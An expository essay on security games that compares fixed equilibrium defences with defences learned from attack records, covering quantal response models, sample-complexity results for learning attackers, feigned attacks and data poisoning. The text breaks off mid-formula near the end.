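# Learning an attacker's behaviour and best-responding to it, instead of playing a fixed equilibrium defence

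## Equilibrium defences and learned defences

In game theory, a security game is a contest between a defender who has too few resources to protect every target and an attacker who picks one target to hit. Police with a few dog teams to cover eight airport terminals face this problem, as do rangers who can patrol only part of a park where poachers lay snares. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) describes two working applications. ARMOR helps police place checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport, and IRIS helps assign armed marshals to US commercial flights.

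A defender can plan patrols in two ways. The first is to assume a perfectly rational attacker and play an equilibrium strategy, which already accounts for the attacker's best reply. This defence is fixed and requires no record of past attacks. The second is to model the particular attacker from past behaviour and play whatever does best against that model. If the attacker makes mistakes or follows habits, the learned defence can outperform the equilibrium strategy. It can also do much worse, because the model may be wrong and the attacker may have deliberately misled the defender.

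### One guard, two targets

*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) describes a small game in which one guard protects two targets, A and B. The defender loses 1 if an attack on either target succeeds. The attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on A and 1 from a successful attack on B. If the guard catches the attacker, both sides get 0. The attacker's full set of payoffs is his *type*.

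The defender's strategy is a *coverage*, the probability that she protects each target. With coverage (3/4, 1/4), the guard is at A on three days out of four, chosen at random. The standard assumption is that the attacker can watch long enough to learn these probabilities but cannot tell where the guard will stand on the day of the attack.

If A has coverage c, B has coverage 1 − c. An attack on A succeeds with probability 1 − c, so the attacker expects to gain 3(1 − c) and the defender expects to lose 1 − c. An attack on B succeeds with probability c, so the attacker expects to gain c and the defender expects to lose c. A player's *best response* is the strategy that does best against a given strategy of the other player.

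A defender who knows nothing about what the attacker wants can still play her *maximin* strategy, the one with the best guaranteed result. Here she minimises the larger of 1 − c and c, which gives coverage (1/2, 1/2) and an expected loss of 0.5 wherever he strikes.

If she knows his payoffs, she can do better than maximin. At (1/2, 1/2) an attack on A is worth 1.5 to him and an attack on B only 0.5, so he attacks A. As she shifts coverage towards A, he keeps attacking it but succeeds less often, until c reaches 3/4 and both targets are worth 0.75 to him. If she shifts any more, he switches to B, which is then covered less than a quarter of the time. Coverage (3/4, 1/4) is the *strong Stackelberg equilibrium* strategy, which is her best public commitment when the attacker sees it, responds optimally and breaks ties in her favour. He attacks A, and she loses 0.25, half the maximin loss.

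That figure depends on how the attacker breaks a tie. The attacker is indifferent between A and B, and if the attacker chooses B, the defender loses 0.75. The usual fix is to reduce coverage of A slightly. With 0.74 at A, a perfectly rational attacker strictly prefers A, and the defender loses 0.26. This works only if the attacker notices a difference of 0.04 and acts on it every time.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. It involves no public commitment, so it suits cases where the attacker cannot observe the patrols. In this game the defender's Nash strategy is again (3/4, 1/4), but the attacker now splits his attacks evenly. If he attacked one target more often, she would always guard that target, so she is willing to randomise only when he splits evenly. Her expected loss is 0.5, compared with 0.25 under public commitment, although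 her coverage is the same. The difference comes entirely from what each solution concept assumes about an indifferent attacker.

### When the equilibria agree

In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, the leader–follower, Nash and maximin strategies all coincide, as De Nittis and Trovò (2018) note in *Machine Learning Techniques for Stackelberg Security Games*. If target A were worth 1 to the attacker instead of 3, every concept above would give (1/2, 1/2).

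Real security games are seldom zero-sum. An attacker may care about the cost of mounting the attack or about its propaganda value, neither of which matters much to the defender. Korzhyk and colleagues examined which properties of zero-sum games still hold in this setting. They first show that the defender's Nash strategies are exactly her *minimax* strategies, meaning the coverages that minimise the attacker's best available payoff. They prove this by rescaling the attacker's probabilities, which turns the game into a zero-sum one with the same equilibrium strategies for the defender. She therefore cannot pick the "wrong" equilibrium strategy, because any of her Nash strategies forms an equilibrium with any of the attacker's.

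Minimax and maximin defences can differ a lot. In one example, three targets are equally attractive to the attacker, but the defender gets a payoff of 1, 2 or 3 for catching him at the first, second or third, and nothing if she misses him. The minimax defence minimises the attacker's best payoff by covering all three equally. The maximin defence maximises the defender's guaranteed payoff by covering them with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, so the guard spends most of the time at the target where a catch is worth least to the defender.

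The second result is that every strong Stackelberg strategy is also a Nash strategy if any guard who can cover a group of targets can also cover any subset of it. A defender who does not know whether the attacker is watching then need not choose between the two. The Los Angeles airport game meets this condition, but the air marshals' game does not, because marshals must fly complete tours. Korzhyk and colleagues give a counterexample in which one guard must cover targets in fixed pairs. A defender who can commit puts half her coverage on a pair that nobody would ever attack, because this steers the attacker towards the target she least minds being attacked. Without commitment that half is wasted, so her Nash strategy puts all her coverage on the other pair. The result can also fail when the attacker can hit several targets at once.

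None of these theorems guarantees that an equilibrium strategy is safe in a game that is not zero-sum. Coverage (3/4, 1/4) is a Nash, minimax and Stackelberg strategy, yet its expected loss can reach 0.75, while the maximin strategy's never exceeds 0.5. Its *exploitability*, the amount by which a strategy's worst-case expected loss exceeds the maximin strategy's, is therefore 0.25. A defender who plays this coverage is already relying on the attacker having the assumed payoffs and acting on them.

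### What the zero-sum guarantee is worth

The case for a fixed equilibrium defence is strongest in two-player zero-sum games. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sun, 2016) explains that every equilibrium strategy in these games guarantees the value of the game in expectation, whatever the opponent plays. A Nash strategy in a zero-sum game is a maximin strategy, so its guarantee already covers the worst possible attacker, and an attacker's mistakes cannot push the defender's expected payoff below it.

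Whether an opponent's mistakes earn an equilibrium player more than her guaranteed value depends on the game. *Student of Games* (2021), which describes a learning algorithm for games such as chess and poker, points out that an equilibrium player can win if the opponent errs. In poker, an opponent who folds good hands loses money whether or not anyone has studied him. In rock-paper-scissors, however, the equilibrium strategy plays each move a third of the time and earns zero on average against everybody, including Ganzfried and Sun's opponent, who has played Rock a thousand times in a row. Paper would beat him every round. The maximin guard in the two-target game likewise loses 0.5 however well or badly the attacker plays.

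*StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) gives some figures on how far an opponent must stray from equilibrium before learning their behaviour is worthwhile. The figures come from Leduc Hold'em, a six-card poker game small enough for exact computation. The agent first learned to predict opponents from their past actions, then to move from equilibrium play towards a best response, moving further against more exploitable opponents. It was tested against twelve fixed strategies, made by tilting the equilibrium towards too much calling, folding, raising and so on. Their exploitability ranged from 0.15 to 1.26 big blinds (the usual unit of poker stakes) per hand.

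On average, the agent earned 0.106 big blinds per hand more than the equilibrium strategy did on the same deals. Against the six opponents nearest to equilibrium, the agent did worse than the equilibrium strategy in four cases, by as much as 0.171. It did better against all six of the opponents furthest from equilibrium, though one of those gains was well within the noise. The gain against one hyper-aggressive opponent was 0.821, and without that opponent the average falls to about 0.04. None of the twelve opponents adapted to the agent or tried to fool it. Even in these favourable conditions, learning helped reliably only against opponents with large faults.

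### Quantal response

To profit from an attacker's faults the defender needs a model of them. The commonest is *quantal response*, which McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, brought into game theory from the statistics of choice. Better options attract the attacker more often, but not always. If attacking target i has expected utility U_i for him, he chooses it with probability

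q_i = exp(λU_i) / Σ_j exp(λU_j)

where the sum runs over all targets. The parameter λ sets how reliably he picks the better option. At λ = 0 every exponential equals 1 and he attacks at random. As λ → ∞ the best option takes all the probability and he becomes the perfectly rational attacker of the equilibrium models. In between, small mistakes are common and expensive ones rare.

In McKelvey and Palfrey's original equilibrium, both players err. In *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013) assume that only the attacker errs, because the defender can optimise with a computer. A later variant, subjective utility quantal response, replaces U_i with a weighted sum of the target's coverage, reward and penalty, and estimates the weights from data. It can represent, for example, an attacker who fears guards more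 than expected utility justifies.

A quantal attacker facing the Stackelberg coverage (3/4, 1/4) values both targets at exactly 0.75, so the formula gives each a probability of one half. Rahman, Sayed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Best Response*, prove that exact ties split evenly in this way at every λ, however large. The defender loses 0.25 half the time and 0.75 the other half, for an average of 0.5, which eliminates the promised advantage over maximin. Rahman and colleagues analyse this kind of loss in general.

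The defender can do better by planning for the noise in the attacker's choices. With λ = 1 and coverage (0.625, 0.375), target A is worth 1.125 to the attacker and B is worth 0.625, so the formula predicts he will attack A about 62% of the time. Her expected loss is 0.62 × 0.375 + 0.38 × 0.625, or about 0.469, and no other coverage reduces it by more than a tiny amount. Reducing coverage of A from 3/4 makes A more attractive to him than B, which draws him towards the target she guards more often.

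The improvement over 0.5 is small because an attacker with λ = 1 is hard to predict. At λ = 10, the best coverage is roughly (0.68, 0.32) and the loss falls to about 0.34. As λ grows further, the loss approaches the Stackelberg value of 0.25. At λ = 0, the defender loses 0.5 however she divides the guard's time. In this game, she loses less against a more rational attacker because learned defences benefit from predictable behaviour, which need not be irrational.

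### From an attack record to a defence

A defender rarely knows λ or the underlying payoffs, so she has to estimate them from the *attack record*, the data on past attacks. *End-to-End Game-Focused Learning of Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (Perrault, Wilder and colleagues, 2019) describes the standard procedure as having two stages. First, the defender fits a model that predicts the probability of an attack on each target from the target's features and past coverage. Then she computes the best coverage, assuming the model is correct.

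The defender usually fits a quantal response model by maximum likelihood, choosing the λ that maximises the product of the probabilities of the observed attacks under the model. The second stage is difficult because her expected loss is not a convex function of coverage, so a solver can get stuck at a local optimum. Yang and colleagues handled this by starting the search from 300 random points and keeping the best result.

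A simpler model predicts the attacker's actions from counts, without using utilities. The defender starts with a few imaginary observations of each action, adds one whenever she sees that action, and uses the proportions as her forecast. Ganzfried and Sun prove that the payoff against a probability distribution over opponent strategies equals the payoff against the distribution's average, so she can respond to the average without keeping track of the full distribution.

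The defender then plays the new defence, observes the attacker, updates her model and responds again. She has almost no data in the first rounds. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) discusses one sensible rule for this period, which is to play the equilibrium for a fixed number of rounds while collecting observations. She then starts best-responding if a clear weakness has shown up, and otherwise stays with the equilibrium.

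A model of the attacker fitted to only a few attacks can be badly wrong. Fang, Stone and Tambe (2015), in *When Security Games Go Green*, consider an attacker who slightly prefers less protected targets and chooses between two targets almost at random. If a model is fitted to a single attack by maximum likelihood, the parameter estimate diverges to infinity, and the model predicts that he will always attack the more protected target or always the less protected one, depending on which he happened to hit. They instead keep a probability distribution over possible parameter values and update it by Bayes' rule.

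Predictive accuracy is also not quite the right goal, because a less accurate model of the attacker can produce a better defence. Perrault and colleagues describe a game with one guard and three targets, which the attacker values at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. An estimate of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 misses the third target's value entirely but yields the optimal coverage, while a much closer estimate that slightly overrates the third target yields suboptimal coverage. They therefore train the model directly on how well the resulting defence performs.

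When the game is repeated, the attacker can learn too. Fang and colleagues imagine a ranger who has split her days evenly between two areas and catches half the snares. The poachers revise their plans every two weeks, based on what they last saw her do. If she spends the first half of January entirely in one area, she catches the half of the snares laid there. The poachers then move all their snares to the other area, and she moves there too and catches them all. Over the month she catches 75%, though the poachers may have noticed her strategy by February.

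### Betting on a habit

A defender is most clearly tempted to abandon the equilibrium when the attacker does not respond to the guard at all. *Zero-Determinant Strategy in Stochastic Stackelberg Asymmetric Security Game* (2023) calls such an attacker "stubborn" and observes that a Stackelberg defence is unsuitable against him, because its whole advantage comes from influencing an attacker who reacts.

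Suppose that in the two-target game the attacker hits A 80% of the time out of habit. With coverage c at A, the defender's expected loss is 0.8(1 − c) + 0.2c, or 0.8 − 0.6c. This falls as c rises, so her best response is to guard A all the time. Her expected loss is then 0.2, well below both the maximin loss and the loss expected under the Stackelberg strategy. But if he switches to B, which is now unguarded, she loses 1 every time.

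The table gives her expected loss for four coverages against four attackers. The perfectly rational one breaks ties in her favour.

| Coverage (A, B) | Perfectly rational | Quantal, λ = 1 | 80% habit | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| (0.625, 0.375) | 0.375 | 0.469 | 0.425 | 0.625 |
| (0.75, 0.25) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| (1, 0) | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

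Let p be the probability that the habit is real, and suppose that otherwise the attacker always strikes B. Guarding only A then gives an average loss of 0.2p + (1 − p), which is below 0.5 once p exceeds 0.625. A defender who is 70% confident should therefore guard only A if she cares about the average loss, but not if she cannot tolerate the bad outcome. With intermediate coverages, each extra 0.1 of exploitability reduces the average loss against the habit by 0.06. The trade-off can be better in larger games. Ganzfried and Sun report earlier poker work on a strategy that assumes the opponent follows the model with probability 0.95 or 0.99 and otherwise plays the perfect counter. It won nearly as much as a full best response while being far less exploitable.

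A long record of attacks does not by itself show which model of the attacker is right. Suppose the defender has played (1/2, 1/2) all season and 80 of 100 attacks have hit A. The habit model and quantal response with λ at about 1.39 both fit these data perfectly. Yet her best response under the habit model is to guard only A, while under quantal response it is about (0.63, 0.37), with an expected loss of 0.46. If she guards only A and the attacker is in fact quantal, he observes this and sends 80% of his attacks to B, and her expected loss is 0.8. A hundred more attacks under the same coverage would not help her tell the two models apart, so she has to vary the coverage and see whether he reacts.

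Ganzfried and Sun describe how the defender can be wrong about the attacker even with the right kind of model. A small sample may show a pattern by chance. The attacker may have changed, either by improving or by adapting. Or he may have played one way early on to draw a response that he could then exploit. If the error is small and the attacker's strategy is fixed, the harm is also small, because the defender's payoff varies smoothly with his probabilities. For example, if she thinks he makes a particular choice 80% of the time and the true figure is 75%, her expected loss is 0.25 instead of 0.2. The harm from deception isn't limited in this way, because the attacker chooses how large the error will be.

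### Two kinds of manipulated data

"Manipulated data" can mean two things here, and they call for different defences.

A defender can learn a false model of the attacker from a falsified attack record. Someone may have altered the entries, or the attacker may have engaged in *feigned behaviour*, making attacks he would not otherwise choose in order to mislead her. For example, an attacker who prefers A might hit B for a while. He gives up some payoff with each of these attacks, hoping to recover it once she has moved her guard. Gan and colleagues study an attacker who feigns a whole set of payoffs in this way.

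The other is a poisoned training set, where the defender is protecting a machine-learning system such as a spam filter. The attacker inserts or alters examples in the training data so that the system makes mistakes he can use or works badly in general. This is *data poisoning*, and the false examples are themselves the attack. The poisoner is also the opponent whose behaviour the defender might try to learn, namely how many examples he inserts and how far from the genuine ones he dares to place them. Instead of choosing coverage, she chooses how to filter the data or how to train on what is left.

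Gan and colleagues briefly liken their attacker's feigned payoffs to poisoned training data. The two are similar, but the defender's fallback differs. A defender who faces a falsified record can always ignore it and play a maximin strategy, which uses no information about the attacker. His deception then can't affect her, though she gives up the gains she could have made by responding to his behaviour. A defender with a poisoned training set can't discard the data, because without it she has no system to protect, so even her most cautious strategy must use examples that the attacker may have written.

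## Theorems on how much data it takes to learn an honest attacker

An attacker who never tries to mislead the defender is the easiest kind to learn. But the defender may need to observe only a handful of attacks or more than anyone could record, depending on what she already knows about how he chooses.

### Querying a rational attacker

Suppose the defender in the two-target game knows that the attacker is perfectly rational but does not know what he gains from A or B. In each *query*, she commits to a coverage, sees which target he attacks, and uses the result to choose the next coverage. With coverage 0.5 at A he attacks A, so he must switch to B at some higher coverage. At 0.75 he is indifferent; suppose he still attacks A. At 0.875 he attacks B. Each query halves the remaining range, and after seven she knows that he switches somewhere between 0.75 and 0.758. A switch at 0.75 means that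 A is worth three times as much to him as B. She cannot learn from these queries whether the values are 3 and 1 or 300 and 100, but the best coverage is the same in either case.

In the last five of the seven search queries, she guards A too heavily and he hits B, so her expected losses total about 1.24 more than they would under maximin. She can then play 0.74 at A, which loses 0.24 less per attack than maximin, so she is ahead after six more attacks.

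Letchford, Conitzer and Munagala extended this kind of search to any game in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds, in *Learning and Approximating the Optimal Strategy to Commit To* (2009). To rule out deception, they assume either that a new attacker arrives in every round or that the attacker cares only about the current round.

The defender's possible strategies divide into regions, one for each attack that is ever the attacker's best response, with flat boundaries between them. The algorithm first tries random strategies until it has a point in every region above some minimum size. For each attack it keeps an overestimate of the region, which starts as the whole space. Where two overestimates overlap, it queries a point in the overlap and runs a binary search from there towards a known point in a different region. This finds one point on an undiscovered boundary,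 and a few more binary searches close to that point determine the boundary's direction. Once no overestimates overlap, the defender computes the best strategy within each region and plays the best of these.

With high probability this takes on the order of

Fk log k + dk²L

queries. Here k is the number of attacks open to the attacker, d is the number of pure strategies open to the defender (complete assignments of guards, with nothing left to chance), and L is the number of bits of precision in the solution. F is 1 divided by the smallest region's share of the space. If some attack is optimal against only a millionth of her strategies, F is a million, because random sampling takes that long to find it.

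In security games d is also a problem, because ten guards who each choose between two posts have 1,024 possible deployments, and every extra guard doubles the number. *Learning Optimal Commitment to Overcome Insecurity* (Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia, 2014) avoids this by searching over coverages, which need only one number per target. It also replaces random sampling with a more direct way of finding new regions. The defender works out her best coverage assuming the attacker will hit only targets he is already known to attack, and leaves the other targets almost unprotected. If he attacks one of those, she has found a new region. If he still attacks none of them, her optimal strategy cannot lead him to attack any of them.

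For n targets, their algorithm comes within ε of the defender's best payoff, with probability at least 1 − δ, after on the order of

n^6.5 (log(n/εδ) + L)

queries, where L now measures how many bits it takes to write down the payoffs. They assume that if any coverage induces an attack on a given target, then so does every coverage within a distance of 1/2^L of some point. Without an assumption of this sort the task can be impossible. Blum and colleagues give the example of a defender who would suffer badly from an attack on any target but the first, facing an attacker who hits the first only under one very specific coverage. She could query for ever without finding it.

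Peng, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Optimal Strategies to Commit To*, reduced the requirement for security games to about n³L. With ten targets, n^6.5 is roughly 3.2 million and n³ is 1,000, though neither figure includes L or constant factors. The reduction comes from checking a whole region with a single query. The defender guards a known target as heavily as she can while the attacker still prefers it to the other known targets, and leaves every undiscovered target unguarded. If he still attacks the known target, he would not prefer an undiscovered target anywhere in that region.

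This shortcut works because an attacker's payoff from a target depends only on how well the defender guards that target. Peng and colleagues prove that in general games, which lack this structure, the number of queries any algorithm needs in the worst case grows exponentially with the number of defender actions. One of the attacker's options may be optimal only in a tiny region at one corner of the region where another is optimal. That larger region can have exponentially many corners, and querying one gives no information about the others. A later algorithm, in *The Sample Complexity of Stackelberg Games* (2024), also samples strategies at random from the part of the space it has not yet accounted for. A parameter sets the precision of those random strategies, which trades the number of queries against the probability that the algorithm finishes correctly.

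All of these algorithms rely on the attacker giving his true best response every time. In the two-target game with equal coverage, a quantal attacker with λ = 1 hits B 27% of the time. If he does so on the first query, the binary search stays below 0.5 from then on and never gets near 3/4. Blum and colleagues concede that learning by trial may be questionable against terrorists, but consider it perfectly reasonable against smugglers, whom the defender meets in routine operations.

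### What an attacker's mistakes reveal

A perfectly rational attacker who faces equal coverage attacks A every day. A thousand such days tell the defender no more than one: he prefers A. A quantal attacker sometimes hits B, and how often he does so shows how much he prefers A. If the formula for quantal response is written once for target i and once for target j, and one is divided by the other, the sum in the denominator cancels. Taking logarithms leaves

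log(q_i / q_j) = λ(U_i − U_j)

At equal coverage in the two-target game, the attacker's utilities are 1.5 for A and 0.5 for B, a difference of 1. If 73% of attacks hit A, the left-hand side is log(0.73/0.27), or about 0.99, so λ is about 1. The 95% margin of error on this estimate is about ±0.44 with 100 attacks and ±0.14 with 1,000.

Wu, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games*, call this "the blessing of bounded rationality". In one of their examples, the follower gets 1 from one action and 0.9 from another, whatever the leader does. A perfectly rational follower never takes the worse action, so the leader cannot learn how much worse it is and doesn't need to. She plays the strategy that earns her 1.1 against the better action, even though it would earn −99 against the worse one. With λ = 8, the follower chooses the worse action 31% of the time, and that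 strategy then loses her about 30 per round on average. Her other strategy earns 100 against the worse action and 0.9 against the better, an average of about 32. She can learn of this risk from data on the imperfect follower's choices before she commits to a strategy.

For a game with m leader actions and n follower actions, Wu and colleagues prove that m queries are enough to recover everything relevant about the follower's payoffs if the leader sees his exact probabilities each time. The number does not depend on n. In practice she sees only individual choices, and then needs on the order of

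m log(mn/δ) / (ρε²)

of them. Here δ is the permitted probability of failure, and ρ is the smallest probability with which the follower takes any action under the strategies she tries. The average error in the recovered payoffs is then ε/λ. Both results assume that she already knows λ.

An attacker's errors help the defender learn only up to a point. An attacker who hardly ever errs is hard to learn because his ρ is tiny, but so is one who errs almost at random, since his choices barely depend on his payoffs. The table shows this for the two-target game at equal coverage. It gives the approximate number of attacks a defender who knows λ needs to estimate the difference between the two utilities, which is 1, with a standard error of 0.1.

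| λ | Attacks needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40,000 |
| 1 | 510 |
| 2 | 240 |
| 10 | 22,000 |

Against the attacker with λ = 10, the defender can learn much more from each attack by changing the coverage. With 0.7 at A, the utilities differ by only 0.2, so he attacks B about 12% of the time. One version of Wu and colleagues' algorithm does something similar. If nearly all the responses to a strategy are the same, it mixes that strategy with a random one and restarts the count. In their simulated games this helped against fairly rational followers, but performance still fell as λ rose further. If the follower is perfectly rational, the leader can't infer the size of a preference from response frequencies and has to search for boundaries again.

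### Three coverages are enough

If the defender assumes a simple form for the attacker's utilities, she can observe his responses to a few coverages and predict his responses to all the others. In the two-target game, suppose 73% of attacks hit A at coverage 0.5 and 50% hit A at coverage 0.75. The log-ratios of attacks on A to attacks on B are then 1 and 0. If the log-ratio is linear in coverage c, it is 3 − 4c. At c = 0.625 this gives 0.5, so she predicts that 62% of attacks will hit A. A coverage of 0.625 is the best against this attacker, and she can find it without having played it.

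*Three Strategies to Success* (Haghtalab, Fang and colleagues, 2016) proves a general result of this kind. It assumes the attacker's utility for target t is w_t p_t + c_t, where p_t is the target's coverage and w_t and c_t are unknown numbers specific to the target. The attacker chooses each target with probability proportional to the exponential of its utility, and does not adapt over time. This model generalises subjective utility quantal response, with λ absorbed into w_t and c_t.

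Counting the unknowns shows why three coverages are needed. With n targets there are 2n of them, but adding the same constant to every utility changes nothing, which leaves 2n − 1. Each coverage supplies n − 1 independent log-ratios. Two coverages supply 2n − 2, one too few, and a third supplies more than enough. (The two-target calculation got by with two because its one guard is always on duty, so coverage of B is fixed by coverage of A. The defender cannot separate w_A from w_B there, but she needs only their sum.)

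Because she sees a limited number of attacks, her log-ratios contain sampling error. Haghtalab and colleagues show that she learns every utility to within ε at every level of coverage, with probability at least 1 − δ, if she observes on the order of

(1/ρ) · (1/(ενκ))² · log(n/δ)

attacks under each of the three coverages. As before, ρ is the smallest probability of attack on any target. The symbol ν is the smallest difference between any two of the three coverages at any target. The symbol κ measures how far the three are from varying in lockstep. For coverages p, q and r, it is the smallest value, over all targets t other than the last target n, of

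|(p_t − q_t)(p_n − r_n) − (p_n − q_n)(p_t − r_t)|

(Haghtalab and colleagues write λ for κ, but their λ is unrelated to the attacker's rationality.) Solving for the unknowns involves dividing by quantities about the size of ν and κ, so small values magnify the sampling error. If the defender halves the gaps between the three coverages, ν halves, κ falls to a quarter, and the bound rises 64-fold.

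In simulations with 8, 12 and 16 targets, Haghtalab and colleagues used three coverages that differed by at least 0.12 at every target. With more than 2,000 attacks under each coverage, the largest error in any predicted attack probability was at most about 0.02. They note that rangers in some areas find over a thousand snares a year, each of which counts as an attack. When they chose the three coverages at random instead, the average product νκ for eight targets dropped from 0.498 to 0.045, and the errors shrank much more slowly with more data.

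This method is much safer to use than the query algorithms, because the defender never has to play a terrible coverage to find a boundary. She can play whichever coverage looks best so far, as long as she changes it enough between seasons, and she can also use old records. The main difficulty is that these records show where rangers went, not the probabilities they were following. Haghtalab and colleagues suggest treating all the patrols from one period, such as a winter, as draws from a single randomised strategy.

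The result depends heavily on the utilities being straight lines. Haghtalab and colleagues also cover utilities that follow any curve no steeper than some limit, which they approximate with polynomials. If the limit is 1 and the permitted error is 0.1, the polynomial has degree 120 and the theorem requires 241 coverages. The number of attacks required under each coverage includes the factor 1/ν^240. At least 121 of the coverages must differ from one another at nearly every target, so ν is at most 1/120 and the factor alone has about 500 digits. They describe the extension as of more theoretical than practical interest.

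### Learning the response directly

*Learning Adversary Behavior in Security Games* (Sinha, Kar and Tambe, 2015) studies how to learn the attacker's *response function*, the rule that turns any coverage into a set of attack probabilities. It uses the PAC ("probably approximately correct") framework, a standard way of asking how much data a learner needs. Each data point pairs a coverage with the target attacked under it, and the pairs are drawn independently from an unknown distribution. The defender picks a family of possible response functions and chooses the member that gives the recorded attacks the highest likelihood. The theorems give the number of pairs she needs so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected error of her choice is within α of the lowest in the family. A function's error on a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the target attacked.

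For generalised subjective utility quantal response with T targets, the number is on the order of

(1/α²)(log(1/δ) + T log(T/α))

If the same weights on coverage, reward and penalty apply to every target, T log(T/α) becomes log(T/α), because extra targets add no new unknowns. For a family restricted only in how fast the response may change as coverage changes, the number is on the order of

(1/α²)(log(1/δ) + T^(T+1)/α^T)

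With ten targets and α = 0.1, the term T log(T/α) is about 46, while T^(T+1)/α^T is 10²¹. Halving α requires a little over four times as much data in the quantal family and about 4,000 times as much in the flexible one. The formulas show how much an assumption about the form of the attacker's behaviour helps when the record is small, but their constants are too large for them to be much use in planning a season's data collection. At α = 0.1, the full bound starts with a factor of at least 57,600.

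A PAC guarantee applies only to coverages like those in the record. Sinha and colleagues give the extreme case of a defender who has always played the same poor coverage. She can predict attacks under it almost perfectly, and so satisfy the guarantee, while knowing nothing about how the attacker would respond to a better one. They use this to explain why models that predicted attacks accurately in earlier work had produced poor defences. They advise collecting attacks against a wide variety of coverages instead of many attacks against a few.

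Haghtalab and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite, dividing a record into a few coverages with many attacks under each. The two recommendations differ on how far the defender can extrapolate. If the attacker's utilities are straight lines, three well-separated coverages determine them everywhere, and a fourth adds little except more data. If the defender is unsure of their shape, she can trust her predictions only near coverages she has tried. The theorems don't establish which case applies, but she can test the straight-line assumption by fitting the model to three coverages and predicting the attacks under a fourth. If the predictions are wrong, the assumption is too.

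### Different attackers, same attacks

A defender cannot learn some facts about an attacker, however much data it collects. Adding 5 to the value of every attack leaves the differences between utilities unchanged, so a quantal attacker behaves as before. Doubling every payoff and halving λ also leaves behaviour unchanged, because only their product appears in the formula. In the two-target game, an attacker with payoffs 3 and 1 and λ = 1 is indistinguishable from one with payoffs 30 and 10 and λ = 0.1. The defender could work out λ from the 73% share of attacks on A only because it already knew the payoffs. When De Nittis and Trovò describe fitting subjective utility quantal response, they set λ to 1, so the fitted weights include the scale.

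Neither ambiguity harms the defence, since the indistinguishable attackers respond in the same way to every coverage. But a fitted λ is not a measure of intelligence, because a rise from one year to the next may mean that poachers have become more careful or that the price of ivory has gone up.

Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026), in *SHERLOC*, found a broader ambiguity in attacks on machine-learning systems. Their attacker alters the inputs to a model already in use, not its training data. He is described by his knowledge (what he believes the model to be), his capability (which alterations he can make) and his objective (which changes in the output he wants). They prove that when the model is linear, for any observed alteration and any given knowledge and objective, some capability makes that alteration optimal. One such capability lets him make exactly those alterations that, given his knowledge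 and objective, are worth no more to him than the one observed. The theorem also covers the cases in which capability and either knowledge or objective are given and the remaining one is chosen to fit.

In their experiments, a program searches for an attacker who would have produced the observed attacks. On several linear problems it reproduced the attacks almost perfectly, yet its estimates of the attacker's characteristics were sometimes further from the truth than its starting guess. On synthetic linear data, the score for recovering capability fell from 1 (perfect) with two input dimensions to 0.07 with sixteen, even with some extra information. The program learned more from attacks on curved models, because the best alteration then differs from one input to the next. With a quadratic model and synthetic data, it recovered capability and objective almost exactly, but its score for knowledge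 with twelve dimensions stayed at about 0.5 whether it was given 100 attacks or 5,000.

Choi and colleagues then trained models to resist the inferred attacker and compared them with models trained to resist the true one. In most cases where knowing the true attacker helped, the inferred attacker gave about 90–100% of the benefit. These cases included a handwritten-digit task on which the program had learned almost nothing about the attacker's actual knowledge. But the benefit of knowing the true attacker was small, at most 0.065 on any classification task, and too small to judge when the attacker's capability was the unknown.

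A defender therefore does not need to know why the attacker acts as he does, as long as the rival explanations predict the same response to her new defence. But their predictions can differ. In the two-target game, the habit model and quantal response can fit the same record at equal coverage but imply very different defences.

### From a wrong estimate to a worse defence

Small errors can cause large losses against a perfectly rational attacker, because his response changes abruptly. Suppose the defender in the two-target game thinks he switches targets when she covers A with probability 0.76. If she uses that probability, he attacks B and she loses 0.76 instead of 0.25. She therefore needs a margin of safety, and Wu and colleagues show how large to make it. For each attack, there is a largest amount by which she can make it better for him than all the others, and σ is the smallest of these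 amounts. If the errors in her estimated payoffs add up to at most ε, she should give weight 3ε/σ to the strategy that most strongly encourages the attack she wants, and the remaining weight to her estimated optimum. Her loss from doing so is proportional to ε/σ.

In the two-target game, σ is 1 because the defender can make B at most 1 better than A for the attacker, by always guarding A and leaving B unguarded. With ε = 0.01, the defender puts 3% weight on the strategy that most encourages an attack on A, which is to leave A unguarded. This lowers her coverage of A from 0.75 to 0.7275. The attacker now prefers A by 0.09, easily enough to outweigh the error, and the defender loses 0.2725 instead of 0.25.

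A quantal attacker's response changes smoothly, so the defender needs no such margin. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that if every estimated utility is within ε of its true value (with ε at most 1/4) and the defender's payoffs lie between −1 and 1, her chosen coverage earns a payoff within 8ε of the best possible. An error of ε in the utilities changes each predicted attack probability by a factor of at most e^(2ε), which changes her predicted payoff from any coverage by at most 4ε. She may overrate her chosen coverage and underrate the best one by up to 4ε each, so she loses at most 8ε.

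To be sure of losing no more than 0.1, she would need ε = 0.0125. The factor 1/ε² in the three-coverage theorem is then 6,400, and with ten targets 1/ρ is at least 10, so she would already need tens of thousands of attacks under each coverage. The actual loss can be far smaller than the guaranteed limit. In the two-target game, if the true λ is 1, the defender who knows the payoffs and estimates λ from 100 attacks will usually get a value between about 0.55 and 1.45. The best coverage of A stays between 0.62 and 0.64 across that range, and she loses less than 0.001 per attack from her error in λ.

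More data cannot repair a model of the wrong form. Sinha and colleagues include this in their own bound on the defender's shortfall, which is

2√2 · Δ + (K + 1 + 6K′)r, with Δ = (α + b)^(1/3)

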